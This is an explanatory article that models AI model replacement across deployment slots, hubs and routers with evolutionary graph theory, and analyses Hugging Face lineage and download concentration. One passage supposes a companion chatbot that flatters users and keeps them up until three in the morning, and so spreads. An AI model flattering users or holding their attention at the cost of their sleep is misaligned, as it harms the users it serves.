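# Model hubs, app stores and API routers as replacement graphs for AI variants

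## What is a replacement graph?

A replacement graph is a network that shows where one AI model can replace another. Its nodes are deployment slots, meaning places that run one model at a time: an application, an account's default setting, or a name under which software requests a model. An edge from slot A to slot B means that a copy of the model in A can replace the model in B. The idea comes from evolutionary graph theory, a branch of mathematical biology. Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak started the field with *Evolutionary dynamics on graphs* (2005), in which they studied how the layout of a population changes a newcomer's odds of taking it over. They found that the layout can greatly increase the effect of a small advantage or eliminate it.

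Biologists worked out this mathematics for cells and organisms. Nobody appears to have measured a full replacement graph for AI models, though platforms publish parts of one, such as default settings and retirement dates. The theorems hold for idealised populations, and applying them to AI models is an inference that needs separate evidence.

### One model swapped for another

On 17 May 2026 GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, changed the base model of its coding assistant, Copilot, from GPT-4.1 to OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex for every organisation on the Business and Enterprise plans (*GPT-5.3-Codex is now the base model for Copilot Business and Enterprise*, 2026). The base model runs when an organisation has not yet approved any other. The switch followed the timetable in GitHub's *Base and long-term support (LTS) models*: GitHub announces the new model, customers get 60 days to update the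 Copilot extension in their code editors, and on day 60 GitHub turns the model on for everybody.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex are variants, meaning distinct models or versions that compete for use, and each organisation's default is a slot. GitHub changed the defaults itself, so the new model did not spread from one organisation to another. A variant can lose the default slot and still be available elsewhere in the same product. GitHub kept GPT-4.1 enabled for the time being and planned to phase it out alongside a billing change on 1 June.

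The reverse happened to GPT-5.3-Codex when GitHub removed it from the menu of models that students can pick from (GitHub, *Copilot Student GPT-5.3-Codex removal from model picker*, 2026). Students could still reach it, but only when Copilot's automatic selection chose it. Just under three weeks later, it became the business default. The variant gained slots among companies as it became less available to students, and a count of "models in use" would miss both changes.

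Copilot is a single product, but many models reach their users through larger channels, which do different jobs. A model hub, such as Hugging Face, stores model files that other people can download, alter and upload again. A new model on the hub takes over a slot only when somebody downstream installs it. An app store, such as Apple's, distributes finished applications. Each app's developer chooses its model and can change it later, often without the user noticing, so the store directs people to apps and only indirectly to models.

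A cloud catalogue is a list of models that a provider runs on its own machines. A customer's software requests a model by its identifier, and the provider decides when that identifier stops working. Google, for instance, publishes a release date for each of its models and, where it has set one, a retirement date. A request that names a retired model typically gets a 404 ("not found") error. An API is the interface through which one program calls another. An API router takes each request from an application and forwards it to one of many models under some rule about price, speed or quality, so the choice can change from one request to the next. Copilot's automatic selection does much the same inside one product, where GitHub says its aim is to "match each request with the strongest model for the job".

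### The Moran process

Before any network comes in, the theory needs an account of competition in a population with no structure. The usual one is the Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran introduced in 1958. It keeps the population at a fixed size, N, and runs in small steps, which *Limits on amplifiers of natural selection under death-Birth updating* sets out as follows:

1. Pick one individual to copy, at random but in proportion to fitness.
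2. Pick one individual to remove, purely at random.
3. Put the copy in the place of the removed individual.

These steps repeat until only one variant remains. Suppose 99 of 100 slots run an established variant with fitness 1, and one runs a new variant with fitness r. If r is 1.1, the chance that the next copy comes from the new variant is 1.1/100.1, or about 1.1%, compared with 1% for a variant with no advantage.

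The question is how often the new variant ends up in every slot. This is its fixation probability, and the derivation is short enough to follow in full. Hindersin and Traulsen (2015), in *Most Undirected Random Graphs Are Amplifiers of Selection for Birth-Death Dynamics*, start from the moment when the new variant holds j slots. It gains a slot if the process copies it and the copy lands on an established variant, which happens with probability

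[jr / (jr + N − j)] × [(N − j) / (N − 1)].

It loses a slot if the process copies an established variant and the copy lands on a new one, with probability

[(N − j) / (jr + N − j)] × [j / (N − 1)].

Divide the chance of a loss by the chance of a gain and nearly everything cancels. What remains is 1/r, whatever the value of j. The competition is therefore a random walk with a constant bias, like a gambler who plays the same slightly favourable game until he has either all the money or none of it. For such a walk the chance of winning everything from a single slot is 1 divided by the sum 1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(N−1), which simplifies to

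**fixation probability = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N).**

With N = 100 and r = 1.1, the formula gives about 0.091. At r = 1 it becomes 0/0, but the sum it is derived from has N terms that each equal 1, so the answer is 1/N, or 0.01. At r = 0.9 it gives about 0.000003.

A variant with a 10% advantage that starts in one slot still fails ten times out of eleven, nearly always early, when it holds only a few slots and a few unlucky steps can eliminate it. A larger population barely helps. *Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process* notes that the variant's probability of taking over approaches 1 − 1/r for large N. Starting with more slots helps much more. In the same random walk, a variant that begins with ten slots out of 100 has a chance of about 0.61. This matters for AI because a company can launch a model into many slots at once.

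A variant with a 10% fitness disadvantage is more than 3,000 times less likely to take over than one with no disadvantage. In a large population without structure, selection is much better at keeping out less fit variants than at bringing in fitter ones.

### What fitness means

Fitness in these models refers only to reproduction. EvoLudo's *Evolutionary graph theory*, a page on a site of interactive tutorials, defines it as an individual's reproductive rate. *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory* (Dew and Overton, 2025) takes it to be proportional to birth rate or reproductive success. For AI models, r = 1.1 would mean that people or systems copy a variant into slots 10% more readily than its rival, not that the variant is 10% better at anything.

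A variant's fitness sometimes matches its value to users. GitHub backed its new base model with data on "code survival", which presumably means how much of the code that a model writes stays in the customer's files, and that is a fair sign of usefulness. But a model can also spread because it is cheap, comes preinstalled, or flatters people. If a companion chatbot keeps its users up until three in the morning, and those long sessions lead more developers to build on its model, the model's fitness is above 1, and the formula leaves out the harm to the users' sleep. A more careful model that developers adopt 10% less often has r = 0.9 and, in the example above, about three chances in a million of taking over. A structure that strengthens selection is therefore good only where the traits that get a model copied are also the traits that people ought to want.

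### Putting the process on a graph

In the Moran process, any individual can replace any other. Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak instead put each individual on a node, or slot, of a graph with weighted edges. The weight from slot i to slot j is the probability that when the individual in i reproduces, its copy lands in j. The weights on the edges leaving a slot add up to 1. Each step works as in the Moran process, except that the copy can only go to a neighbour. EvoLudo's *Spatial Moran process* notes that the new variant holding every slot and the new variant dying out are the only stable outcomes on a connected graph with links in both directions.

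The well-mixed case, in which every slot has an equal edge to every other, is the Moran process. Lieberman and colleagues define a slot's temperature as the sum of the weights on its incoming edges, so the variant in a hot slot is replaced more often than the variant in a cold one. If every slot has the same temperature, the fixation probability is the one given by the formula above. This covers rings, square grids and every other graph with symmetric weights. A graph can therefore change a new variant's chance of fixation only if its slots differ in temperature.

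Three uneven graphs come up repeatedly in what follows.

A **star** has one central slot linked in both directions to every outer slot, and no links between the outer slots. With three outer slots, each sends all its copies to the centre, which gives the centre a temperature of 3, while each outer slot has a temperature of 1/3. An AI platform would behave like a star only if it adopted models from its users as well as distributing models to them.

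A **funnel** arranges slots in layers. Many outer slots feed fewer inner ones, which feed fewer still, and the innermost slot feeds back to the outermost layer.

In a **one-way broadcast**, a single source supplies all the other slots and receives nothing back. The source has a temperature of zero, so a new variant can take over only if it starts there, and its chance of doing so is 1/N regardless of its fitness. Lieberman and colleagues gave the example of a company in which only the chief executive's ideas spread. The Copilot switch partly resembles this.

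Hindersin and Traulsen call a graph an amplifier of selection if, compared with a well-mixed population, it raises the fixation probability of fitter variants (r above 1) and lowers that of less fit ones (r below 1). Both conditions must hold, so a graph that raises the fixation probability of every new variant is not an amplifier. A suppressor of selection does the opposite, lowering the fixation probability of fitter variants and raising that of less fit ones.

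Amplification also slows fixation, and the average time to fixation goes to infinity as amplification increases, according to EvoLudo's page on the theory. This may not matter much for organisms, but GitHub guarantees GPT-5.3-Codex to its business customers for only twelve months from its launch. A variant that would probably take over eventually may be withdrawn before it does.

In 2005, Lieberman and colleagues concluded that on large funnels, and on a more elaborate relative of the star called the superstar, any variant with an advantage is practically certain to take over. *On the Fixation Probability of Superstars* (2012) reviews the evidence for this and finds it weak. The original simulations covered only superstars at r = 1.1, in two configurations of around 10,000 slots. Later experiments on randomly generated layered graphs did not test funnels directly, and they did not support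 the claimed probability. The funnel is still a useful shape to look for in AI distribution, but it is not safe to assume that a variant with an advantage is practically certain to take over.

### Does the copy come first, or the vacancy?

So far, each step has begun with a copy. Under this rule, known as birth-death (Bd) updating, the process chooses a variant to copy with probability proportional to its fitness, and the copy then replaces a random neighbour. Under death-birth (dB) updating, a random slot first becomes vacant, and its neighbours then compete by fitness to fill it. The capital letter marks the event that depends on fitness, which is the birth in both cases.

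A star of four slots has one slot in the centre and three outside. A new variant with fitness 2 starts in one of the outer slots, and the established variant, with fitness 1, holds the other three slots.

The total fitness is 5, so birth-death updating copies the new variant with probability 2/5. The copy replaces the variant in the centre, which is the new variant's only neighbour. The process copies the variant in the centre with probability 1/5, and that copy replaces the new variant one time in three, so the new variant disappears with probability 1/15. In every other case nothing changes.

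Under death-birth updating, each slot falls vacant with probability 1/4. If the centre falls vacant, a variant from one of the three outer slots fills it, with probability proportional to fitness. The new variant has 2 of the 4 units of fitness in those slots, so it fills the centre half the time, which gives it a 1/8 chance of gaining a slot. If the new variant's own slot falls vacant, its only neighbour is the centre, so the established variant refills the slot. The new variant therefore disappears with probability 1/4.

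The table adds the case in which the newcomer starts in the centre.

| Rule | Where the new variant starts | Chance that it gains a slot in one step | Chance that it disappears in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth-death | Outer slot | 2/5 | 1/15 |
| Birth-death | Centre | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| Death-birth | Outer slot | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Death-birth | Centre | 3/4 | 1/4 |

A newcomer in an outer slot is six times as likely to gain another slot as to disappear under birth-death updating. Under death-birth updating, it is half as likely to gain another slot as to disappear, even though the variant and the graph are the same.

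The reason is that each outer slot has only one neighbour, so when it falls vacant, that neighbour's variant fills it regardless of fitness. This applies to three out of four vacancies in a four-slot star and 99 out of 100 in a 100-slot star. Under birth-death updating, by contrast, every step begins with a choice among all the variants according to fitness.

The rule makes a small difference even without any structure. In a well-mixed population under death-birth updating the fixation probability, which Hindersin and Traulsen also derive, is

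[(N − 1)/N] × (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^(N−1)).

The extra factor arises because the newcomer's only slot may be the first to fall vacant, however fit the newcomer is. With four slots and r = 2, the probability is about 0.43, compared with 0.53 under birth-death updating. With 100 slots and r = 1.1, the two are nearly equal, at 0.090 and 0.091. Small graphs therefore need a separate well-mixed baseline for each rule.

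Full calculations of which variant ends up with every slot agree with the one-step result. The star is an amplifier under birth-death updating and a suppressor under death-birth updating. Dew and Overton show this for four slots, in a version where a copy may also replace its own parent, and their 100,000 simulated runs match the exact formulas. Other networks show a similar pattern. Hindersin and Traulsen generated thousands of small random networks with two-way links, and almost all of the uneven ones were amplifiers under birth-death updating. Under death-birth updating, they found no amplifiers among graphs of up to 14 nodes.

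Some graphs are neither amplifiers nor suppressors. On a ring of four slots under death-birth updating, a variant with r = 2 takes over with probability 0.421, slightly below the well-mixed 0.429, and a variant with r = 0.5 also does slightly worse than in the well-mixed case. Allen, Sample and colleagues (2019), in *Transient amplifiers of selection and reducers of fixation for death-Birth updating*, call such a graph a reducer of fixation, because both better and worse newcomers are less likely to replace the established variant. They also insist that calling a graph an amplifier or a suppressor requires naming the update rule.

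Where a new variant first appears also matters. The results for the star assume that it is equally likely to appear in any slot, so it usually starts in an outer one. *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution* finds that if new variants appear mostly in the centre, where replacement is most frequent, the star changes from an amplifier to a reducer of fixation, even under birth-death updating.

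Even if somebody mapped the whole network of hubs, stores, catalogues and routers for AI models and found a perfect star, they could not tell from the map alone whether the network helps the fitter variants or shields the rest from them. They would also need to know where new models enter, and whether a new model displaces the old one from its slot or fills the slot after the old one has been retired.

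## What are individuals, copies and deaths among AI models?

In biology, it is fairly clear what replaces what. When a cell divides, one daughter cell takes another cell's place. Among AI models, the population could be the models on a hub, the slots that run them, or the companies that host them behind a router. Birth and death mean something different for each choice, and only slots meet the conditions of the theorems about stars and funnels.

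*The Molecular Clock of Neutral Evolution Can Be Accelerated or Slowed*, a paper on how spatial structure affects the pace of evolution, sets out those conditions strictly. Each of N sites always holds exactly one individual. Each step is a replacement event, which consists of the set of sites that receive a new occupant and a map from each new occupant to its parent.

Suppose five companies each run one model in a customer-service app. Company 2 replaces its model with the one company 3 uses, and company 5 replaces its model with company 4's. The set of replaced sites is {2, 5}, and the map from each replaced site to its source sends 2 to 3 and 5 to 4. The probabilities of all such events make up the replacement rule. *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* (2018) uses this rule to represent every birth, death and movement in the population.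 The replacement graph has an edge from 3 to 2 if the rule allows company 2 to receive a copy from company 3.

The number and identity of the sites must also stay the same over time, which *The coalescent in finite populations with arbitrary, fixed structure* (2022) gives as the main limitation of this approach.

### Three possible populations

| Population | Copy | Death | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
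| Published models on a hub | Somebody uploads a model derived from an existing one | Somebody removes a model from the hub | A model's parent or child |
| Deployment slots | A variant starts running in another slot | Another variant takes over the slot | A slot that can supply the next variant |
| Hosts behind a router | A second host starts serving the same model | A host stops serving the model | A host that can answer the same request |

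Published models are the easiest individuals to count, but they don't replace one another. When a developer uploads a new version of somebody else's model, the original stays on the hub and the population size N grows by one. A variant can therefore never fill the whole population. Counting only the hundred most downloaded models would fix N, because each newcomer would push another model off the list. But a model doesn't reach 37th place by being a copy of the one in 36th, so although models would die by dropping off the list, no edges would connect its places.

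A host isn't a site with a single occupant, because it can serve dozens of models at once. Hosts do compete for the same requests, but a router can move requests between two hosts that run the same model, which changes the hosts' income but not the model that users get. It can also be unclear which model a host is running. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reviews work on identifying models from their answers, including a method that found services sold under a proprietary brand whose answers were statistically indistinguishable from those of a freely downloadable model. If a host offers one model under one name, that name is a slot, and it is simpler to count the slot than the host.

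Slots pass the test while the list of slots stays the same, because a new model can enter a slot only by replacing the old one.

### Slots in real software

Kim's own study shows replacement at this level. He searched GitHub for commits (saved changes to a program's code) in which developers moved away from models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google were withdrawing. In 94% of the changes tied to models already retired, developers edited the program's source code, because the model's name was written into it. About 93% only replaced the old name with a new one. This closely matches the theory's replacement event, with a line of code as the site.

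As a rough guide to the graph's edges, only 8% of the changes that named a new model moved to a different provider, so most slots get their next variant from the company that supplied the last one.

The boundaries between slots are less clear. In 26% of the changes, developers had to edit the model's name in three or more files, so a single application may contain several slots. Of the changes that named a new model, 16% added a second provider alongside the first, which creates a slot without replacing anything. Kim's method also misses abandoned applications, whose slots have disappeared in the theory's terms, because it relies on developers naming the retired model in their commit messages.

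Because Kim looked only for migrations, his figures can't show how common replacement is compared with other changes. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, provide that comparison for open models, whose files anybody can download. They compared successive releases of 310 software projects and found 1,426 changes in the models that the projects used:

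- 1,263 were additions.
- 119 were removals.
- 44 were migrations from one model to another.

This imbalance is partly due to a strict definition of migration. The developer had to remove the old model and add the new one in the same file and commit, with clear evidence that one was meant to replace the other. Adding a model in March and deleting its predecessor in June would be counted as one addition and one removal. But even if every removal were the second half of a slow replacement, there would be only 163 replacements, compared with 1,144 additions that replaced nothing. Some developers added a model only to test one they already had.

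The two studies probably differ so much because a provider can switch off a commercial model, while a downloaded file keeps working. For open models in particular, a replacement graph makes sense only for a chosen set of slots over a limited period, such as every application that called a given model on a given day.

*Exploring the Lifecycle and Maintenance Practices of Pre-Trained Models* (2025) proposes following such a set by tracking each call site (the place in the code that loads a model) and using survival analysis, a statistical method for lifetimes, to estimate how long models last there. This would show how often slots change models, but not where the new models come from. When company 2 adopts the model that company 3 uses, it may have copied company 3, or both may have read the same announcement from OpenAI. In the second case, the edge runs from OpenAI's release to company 2,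 and the graph needs a separate slot for the release. A commit shows the old model and the new one, but seldom why the developer chose the new one, so the nodes of a replacement graph are much easier to observe than its edges.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Model hubs keep a better record of descent. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public hub. Each model there has short, structured metadata giving its licence, task, languages and other details. If a developer made the model by fine-tuning another (training it further on new data), the metadata can include a tag identifying the original. Laufer and colleagues used these tags to link models to their parents.

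They did the same for three other kinds of derivative. A quantisation is a compressed version that stores the model's numbers less precisely, an adapter is a small add-on that changes the model's behaviour, and a merge combines two or more models. One of their examples, IBM's language model Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. The original had 18 children, of which 13 were quantisations and five were fine-tunes. Only two of these, both fine-tunes, had children of their own.

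Many families are similarly shallow. In an appendix, Laufer and colleagues measured each tree's structural virality, a statistic that Goel and colleagues devised to tell whether something spread online from one big source or from person to person. It is the average number of links between two members, taken over all pairs. In a family of 100 models, it is about 2 if one parent has 99 children and about 34 if the models form a single line of descent. Many of the Hugging Face trees scored low, which means that they consist mostly of models derived directly from a popular base model. But there was also a good deal of branching, and some models were nearly 40 generations down.

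The counts for fine-tuning alone agree with this. Of the 191,072 fine-tuned models in the data with a recorded parent, 40,922 (21%) also have a recorded grandparent, and 10,965 (6%) have a great-grandparent.

The lineage tree of a base model and its fine-tunes has the same shape as a one-way broadcast in a replacement graph, but its edges represent descent rather than displacement. Either can occur without the other. A fine-tune of Granite that nobody installs has a parent but displaces nothing. A developer who switches from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic one replaces the first with the second, though neither descends from the other. The fixation formulas need edges that represent displacement, so they can't be applied to a family tree, even a complete one.

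Lineage trees also leave out dead models. Biologists have the same problem when they reconstruct ancestry from living individuals, because the usual ancestral tree doesn't show lines that died out before the present. *Coalescent processes arising in a study of diffusive clustering* extends that tree to account for them. Laufer and colleagues worked from a snapshot of the models on the hub, so any model that its owner had already deleted would be missing.

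The records of surviving models also have gaps. Only about one model in ten has a recorded fine-tuning parent. Companies often release a model in several sizes, and Laufer and colleagues had to treat each size as the founder of a separate family. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that naming a parent is optional and that nobody checks whether the name is right.

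Ogawa and colleagues tried to work out parentage from the models' behaviour. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to the text it trained on, and its descendants keep some of that increase. The researchers used this pattern to identify the right parent 74% of the time in 25 small family trees of models they had built, compared with about 17% for a random guess on most of the trees. But they had the training examples and a list of every task used in the fine-tuning, which an outsider looking at Hugging Face would often lack.

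### What models inherit

Laufer and colleagues also asked whether related models resemble each other, using metadata as a stand-in for DNA. They counted how often each term appears in a model's metadata, gave more weight to rare terms, and compared the resulting lists of numbers. A score of 1 means two models' metadata contain the same terms in the same proportions, and 0 means they share no terms.

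They also tried unweighted counts and a measure based on how many characters must change to turn one text into the other. The general trends were the same for all three measures, both on the metadata and on the model cards, the longer documents that describe each model. They preferred counting terms to counting characters because the difference between "license: mit" and "license: gemma" shouldn't depend on how many letters the two names share.

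Members of a family were much more alike than models picked at random. But two fine-tunes of the same parent were, on average, more like each other than either was like the parent. Random mutation would make siblings less alike than parent and child, because two sets of changes separate siblings and only one separates a child from its parent. Laufer and colleagues conclude that changes are frequent and that children tend to move away from their parents in the same direction.

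Laufer and colleagues checked this on individual traits. Across 320,065 parent-child pairs, the licence changed in 14.98% and the task, such as translation or text generation, changed in 23%. The changes mostly ran in one direction. They could rank the 20 most common licences so that 84% of the changes went down the ranking. For tasks, 95% of the changes followed one ranking.

Licences tended to move from restrictive commercial terms, such as those of Google's Gemma models, to permissive ones such as Apache 2.0, sometimes in apparent breach of the original terms. Lists of supported languages shrank towards English only. Derivative models had cards about half as long as their parents' cards, and about 30% of derivative models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

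The changes in licence and task can't by themselves explain why siblings are more alike than parent and child. Suppose each child changes its licence with probability 0.15, independently of its siblings, so that it matches its parent 85% of the time. Two siblings match if neither changes, which happens 72% of the time, or if both switch to the same new licence, which adds at most another 2%. Siblings would therefore be less alike than parent and child. For siblings to be more alike, either more than half of the children must change a trait, or children of the same parent must tend to change together. Both seem plausible here. Lists of languages may change in most children, and a restrictive licence gives all the children of one model the same reason to drop it.

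These results are about labels, since Laufer and colleagues did not compare the models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or test how the models behave. Two developers who upload their work with the same software may get nearly identical metadata for models that act quite differently. The move to permissive licences might reflect a preference for openness, as Laufer and colleagues suggest, but developers who accept a template's default would produce the same pattern. Licences and language lists also don't show whether a model has inherited its parent's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The study is good evidence that developers change models' descriptions quickly and in consistent directions, unlike the random mutation of textbook biology, but it is weak evidence about whether models inherit traits that matter for safety.

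### Model lineages as units of selection

In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) instead treats whole trained models and their lineages as the units that selection acts on. He counts the millions of weight changes during training as development, like the growth of an embryo. Evolution happens afterwards, when developers choose which finished models to build on and which to abandon. Reproduction means fine-tuning a model, using it to train a successor (distillation), or carrying its design into the next generation. Mutation includes changes to the architecture, the data or the later stages of training.

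He gives four conditions for this to count as Darwinian evolution:

- New models inherit substantial structure from their parents, such as weights, design or data.
- The inherited changes make lineages differ in what they can tell apart about the world.
- The lineages that do better in deployment are more likely to be kept, copied or built upon.
- Success depends on the performance of the whole model across the relevant tasks.

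Much of the argument depends on the third condition. Dalla Riva equates fitness with benchmark performance, which leaves out models that spread because they are cheap or preinstalled.

To derive how such a population changes, he also assumes, among other things, that a model's fitness doesn't depend on which rivals are present. The result is a Wright-Fisher process, in which a new generation replaces the old one all at once and each new model's parent is drawn with probability proportional to fitness. This process is related to the Moran process. In this form it has no graph, so any lineage can fill any place in the next generation.

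Dalla Riva tested the idea on populations of very small language models. In one experiment, the inherited trait was the share of training code that kept its brackets, and selection favoured models that could tell properly bracketed code from scrambled code. Over 25 generations, the average share rose from 0.47 to 0.89. The result shows that selection between models can work when an experimenter sets the rules for reproduction. Dalla Riva says his assumptions are more plausible in such experiments than in the commercial market.

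His account and the slot account differ, for example, when an organisation switches its default from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.3-Codex and nobody modifies either model. One slot now holds a different model, which is a birth and a death in the Moran process. Among lineages, there has been no birth or death, because both models still exist and neither has a new descendant. GPT-5.3-Codex could take ten thousand more slots without having any offspring in this sense.

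Dalla Riva mentions copying and deployment among the things that happen to models, and his mathematics allows an offspring to be identical to its parent. One could therefore count every deployment as a separate member of the population. Each member would then be a variant running in a particular place, which makes this account equivalent to the slot account.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) also follows lineages, but comes a little closer to following slots. In that theory, people at first decide which lineages grow by allocating computing resources to them. Running an unchanged model on a thousand more machines takes more computing resources, so redeployment could at least count as growth.

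If the organisation already ran GPT-5.3-Codex and reinstalled it, nothing would have changed under either account. *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process* describes a copy that replaces an individual of its own type as a wasted reproductive event, because the mix of types in the population stays the same. Counting installations or software updates would therefore overstate the amount of competition.

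The Moran process starts with a new variant already in one slot and follows what happens next. Lineages are still needed to explain where the variant came from, what it inherited, and why so many newcomers differ from their parents in the same way.

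## How concentrated is distribution through model hubs?

People who release a model for download usually put the files on Hugging Face. More than 18 million people use the site to share more than 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Jensen Huang runs the chipmaker Nvidia, which agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face.

Distribution is concentrated in that a single channel may carry nearly all open models, but no model dominates that channel. The most popular one accounted for only 2.8% of downloads in the year to August 2025.

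### Which downloads count

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal logs to track weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. The data cover 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. Four of the researchers worked for Hugging Face.

The hub had 1.88 million models by then. The researchers left out any model with fewer than 200 downloads in total, because hardly anyone but its developer or an automated process was likely to be using it. This removed more than half of the models but only 2.4% of the downloads.

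Repeated downloads were a bigger problem. Hugging Face counts at most one download per user, per model, per day, so a company whose servers fetch the same model 500 times on Monday adds one to the total, and another if they fetch it again on Tuesday. A revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* defends this method because activity across several days is often the best available sign that somebody is still using a model.

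Old models had suspiciously many downloads. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads a small model called OPT-125M for its routine tests, though hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. Longpre and colleagues therefore limited their main analysis to downloads of models that were less than a year old at the time.

The raw counts look very different. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* examined the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The most downloaded was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model from 2021 that turns sentences into lists of numbers for use in search. It had 255.4 million downloads, or 9.1% of the sample's total, and the age limit would exclude all of its recent downloads. Friedman's figures imply about 2.8 billion downloads for the 3,000 models, more than Longpre and colleagues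 counted for 851,000 models over five years. Growth may explain part of the gap, but repeat downloads by software probably explain much of it.

The age limit makes the data less useful for studying replacement, because it excludes old models that are still in use. If a company still relies on a language model from 2018 and downloads it whenever it sets up a new server, those downloads are not counted. In the Moran process, that company's slot belongs to the established variant, which a newcomer has to displace. The filtered data show how demand for new models is divided among them, but not how much of the total demand they have taken from old ones.

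The limit also applies to the upload date, which can be much later than the model's release date. Two of the five most downloaded "new" models in the year to August 2025 were copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. Presumably they counted as new because someone had re-uploaded them.

To check whether the results depended on their choice of limit, the researchers repeated the analysis with a six-month limit and with no limit. In both cases, concentration fell from its early level and rose again in 2025.

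### Two measures of concentration

The main measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. If five developers each have 20% of downloads, the HHI is 5 × 0.2², or 0.2. If one has 60% and the other four have 10% each, it is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1², or 0.4. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the effective number of equal competitors, which is 5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

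Longpre and colleagues also used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same share and approaches 1 when a tiny minority has everything. The Gini coefficient can rise sharply while the HHI stays the same. Suppose ten developers each have 10% of downloads, so that the HHI is 0.1 and the Gini coefficient is 0. If 90 more people then upload models that nobody downloads, the HHI stays at 0.1 but the Gini coefficient rises to 0.9.

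*The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) examined 348,181 models on Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model, and found that over 70% had no downloads, while 1% accounted for 99% of all downloads. These figures imply a Gini coefficient of at least 0.98. But that 1% is about 3,500 models, and if they were all equally popular, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) would be about 0.0003.

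The skew seems to have lasted. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own mid-year figures, reports that 1.5% of repositories, including models and datasets, received 99.2% of downloads. Most uploads therefore find little audience, but the HHI is a better guide to whether the successful ones compete with one dominant rival or with many smaller ones.

### The fall and the rise

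Before late 2022, three American companies, Google, Meta and OpenAI, led the hub with between 40% and 60% of cumulative downloads. The top 100 developers had over 90%. Most of the popular models were small ones that classified text or helped search it.

Longpre and colleagues write that the HHI for nations and developers was highest in this period, "beginning around 0.3 and 0.6 in 2021". The figures can't be right in that order, but they make sense if swapped, with about 0.6 for nations and 0.3 for developers. The HHI is never lower than the square of the largest share, and the United States had over 60% of downloads, so the figure for nations must have been above 0.36. The HHI is also never higher than the largest share, so a figure of 0.6 for developers would require one developer to have at least 60% of downloads, but the three largest together had at most 60%. The swapped figures are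 equivalent to fewer than two equal nations and between three and four equal developers.

After Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, thousands of people trained small add-ons that made it draw in a particular style, and shared them on the hub. Models of this type went from under 1% of downloads to 20% within about a year. The share of downloads from developers outside the top 20 eventually rose from 20% to more than 50%. The HHI and the combined share of the ten largest developers both fell sharply, especially in early 2024. Companies' share of downloads also fell, from about 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while individual users' share rose from 17% to 39%.

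In 2025, concentration began to rise again among models, developers and countries. Longpre and colleagues attribute this to Chinese companies, chiefly DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, which together had about 14% of the past year's downloads. China's share reached 17.1%, ahead of the United States at 15.8%. The researchers suggest that power on the hub may move in cycles, spreading out after a new technology arrives and concentrating again around whoever leads the next one. That is plausible, but their data cover only one fall in concentration and the first eight months of one rise.

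*State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) puts the Chinese share of the past year's downloads at 41%. That is more than double the share in the earlier study by Longpre and colleagues, but the two figures may not be comparable. Longpre and colleagues put 33.8% of downloads under individual users and 23.8% under international or online groups, so a Chinese model that a hobbyist had compressed and uploaded again wouldn't count as Chinese. Hugging Face doesn't explain how it handled such cases.

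The same report attributes 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most popular models. In the underlying study, Longpre and colleagues give that percentage for the 2,875 models that made the weekly top 200 at least once in five years. The hub's downloads are concentrated, but far less so in the study than the report suggests.

### How many developers and models?

The developers' shares for August 2024 to August 2025 are detailed enough to calculate the HHI. They count only models created during that year and credit each one to whoever uploaded the file.

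| Developer | Share of downloads | Squared share |
|---|---|---|
| lmstudio-community | 16.4% | 0.0269 |
| deepseek-ai | 9.6% | 0.0092 |
| comfy | 5.4% | 0.0029 |
| Qwen | 4.6% | 0.0021 |
| stable-diffusion | 3.6% | 0.0013 |
| strangerzonehf | 3.4% | 0.0012 |
| alvdansen | 3.1% | 0.0010 |
| mlx-community | 2.6% | 0.0007 |
| Shakker-Labs | 2.5% | 0.0006 |
| openfree | 2.2% | 0.0005 |
| **Total** | **53.4%** | **0.046** |

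The ten largest developers contribute 0.046 to the HHI. If the remaining 46.6% of downloads were spread across a very large number of tiny developers, they would add almost nothing, and the effective number of developers would be 1/0.046, or about 22. At the other extreme, if every remaining developer were as large as the tenth, with 2.2% of downloads, they would add 0.466 × 0.022, or about 0.010, and the effective number would be about 18.

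Downloads from the hub were therefore as concentrated as if 18 to 22 developers had equal shares, compared with three or four in 2021. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure may attribute downloads to developers differently. The developer in the first row of the table accounts for more than half of the HHI, so its share strongly affects the result.

Downloads were much less concentrated among individual models. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest share, at 2.8%, and the top ten together had 13.2%. The same method gives an HHI between about 0.002 and 0.009, which is what it would be if downloads were split equally among at least 110 models and perhaps as many as 460.

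A yearly average can hide short periods of dominance. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. If ten models led in turn, each with 28% of downloads for a tenth of the year, each would finish the year with 2.8%. A newcomer in March might then face a much stronger leader than the annual figures suggest.

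### The repackagers

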